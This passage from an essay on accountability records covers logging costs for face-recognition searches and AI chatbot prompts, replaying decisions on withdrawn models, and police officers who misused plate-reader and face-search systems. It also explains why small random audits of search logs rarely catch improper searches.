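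Keeping the original and edited images from face searches takes little storage. An uncompressed picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so an original and three edited versions take at most 25 megabytes. Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Even the 2021 searches would need only about 3.4 gigabytes, not counting the source videos, which police keep as evidence anyway.

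If a popular chatbot answers a million questions a day, and each prompt is 8,000 tokens (about 32 kilobytes of text), the prompts would add up to nearly 12 terabytes in a year. Keeping that much in ordinary cloud storage costs a few hundred dollars a month, and less if the deployer stores each repeated passage once and refers to it by its hash. Staff time costs more, because people have to build the log, answer requests and read the records. A deployer could reasonably keep full records for decisions about people and much less detailed ones for requests to shorten an email.

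### When the model is no longer available

Providers regularly withdraw hosted models, and a dispute can easily outlast the model. The deployer would then have a perfect record of the input but no model to run it on. King had the same problem in the Williams case because he did not have the 2019 algorithm.

Much of the record is useful even without replay. A contractor who reads the second sample record can see that 92,400 characters never reached the model and that the analyst changed the instructions after the model answered "keep". Running the prompt on a successor model would give weaker evidence. If the successor answered "cancel" for the shortened contract and "keep" for the full one, that would suggest the missing pages mattered, but the old model might have behaved differently.

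A deployer can also run some replays in advance. If the agency had run its final prompt 20 times on the day of the decision and stored all the answers, anyone could later see whether the decision was close. At 2,900 tokens a prompt, the 20 runs would usually cost less than a dollar. For decisions with serious consequences, an agency could choose an open-weight model and keep its own copy, or require the vendor to preserve old versions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a replay on one of its withdrawn models would be technically possible, but only with the company's help.

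Face galleries need similar care. An expert who repeats a search can use dates to exclude photographs police have added since the original, but can't recover ones they have deleted. So a stranger who ranked above the suspect in 2021 may not appear in the results in 2026.

### False reasons and unread logs

Audits of police logs show that a typed reason can reveal little about why an officer ran a search. Most published examples concern searches for number plates, not faces, but the log entries are similar. In February 2026 prosecutors charged Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, with misconduct. He had allegedly searched Flock's plate-reader system 179 times in two months to track a woman he was dating and her former partner. Each time he entered "investigation" as the reason. According to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations of Using Licence Plate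 Data to Stalk Exes, Strangers*, the case came to light when one victim looked up her plate on a website that publishes Flock logs obtained through public records requests.

Michael Dockery, a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, ran personal searches on Clearview AI's face search system from April to December 2023 and entered a real case number to disguise them, according to American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer's 'misuse' of AI software* (2024). A rule like the one in the NYPD's February 2026 policy, which requires a case or complaint number with every request, would not have stopped him.

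The Evansville police caught an officer using Clearview for personal reasons by checking the search log against other information. Smalley's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons resigns* reports that the department reviewed officers' use of Clearview while negotiating to renew its subscription. The officer had run far more searches than his work could explain, and the stored pictures revealed the misuse because they came mostly from social media rather than security cameras. If the log had held only case numbers, the department would have had much less evidence.

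Routine audits are often too small to find improper searches. *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026) describes how a sergeant in Lincoln, California, reviewed 15 randomly chosen Flock searches in January 2026 for his department's twice-yearly audit. He judged all 15 legitimate, though two lacked a case number. If 1% of a department's searches were improper, a random sample of 15 would contain none of them 86% of the time (0.99^15 ≈ 0.86). Even if 18% were improper, the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none.

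Larger or better-aimed audits do find abuse. The police department in Channahon, Illinois, put an officer on leave in August 2026 after an audit found possible misuse, according to a list kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), which campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Suspected misuse also comes to light by chance. The Marshall Project (2026) describes a San Francisco officer under investigation for using plate readers to look for his wife's stolen car, after an officer from a neighbouring force noticed his social media post about it.

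A department can improve its chances of finding problem searches by sorting the log before sampling it. Counting searches per plate would have put Ayala's two targets near the top. For edited probe images, an auditor could pull every case in which early versions failed and a later one produced the lead, then repeat the search with the original image. Detroit had 28 records in 2024, and reading each for 20 minutes would take a little over nine hours.

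The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists requests, types of crime and leads, but not edits. By the department's own count, no searches broke its policy in 2025. Britain has an outside check on a related technology, live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The country's data protection regulator has audited several forces' use of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

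Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares edited probe images with their originals. New York's inspectors came closest in 2022, but the log they needed did not exist. Even if no official ever reads such a log, a defence lawyer has good reason to read a client's record, and to read it more closely than a sergeant checking 15 random entries.
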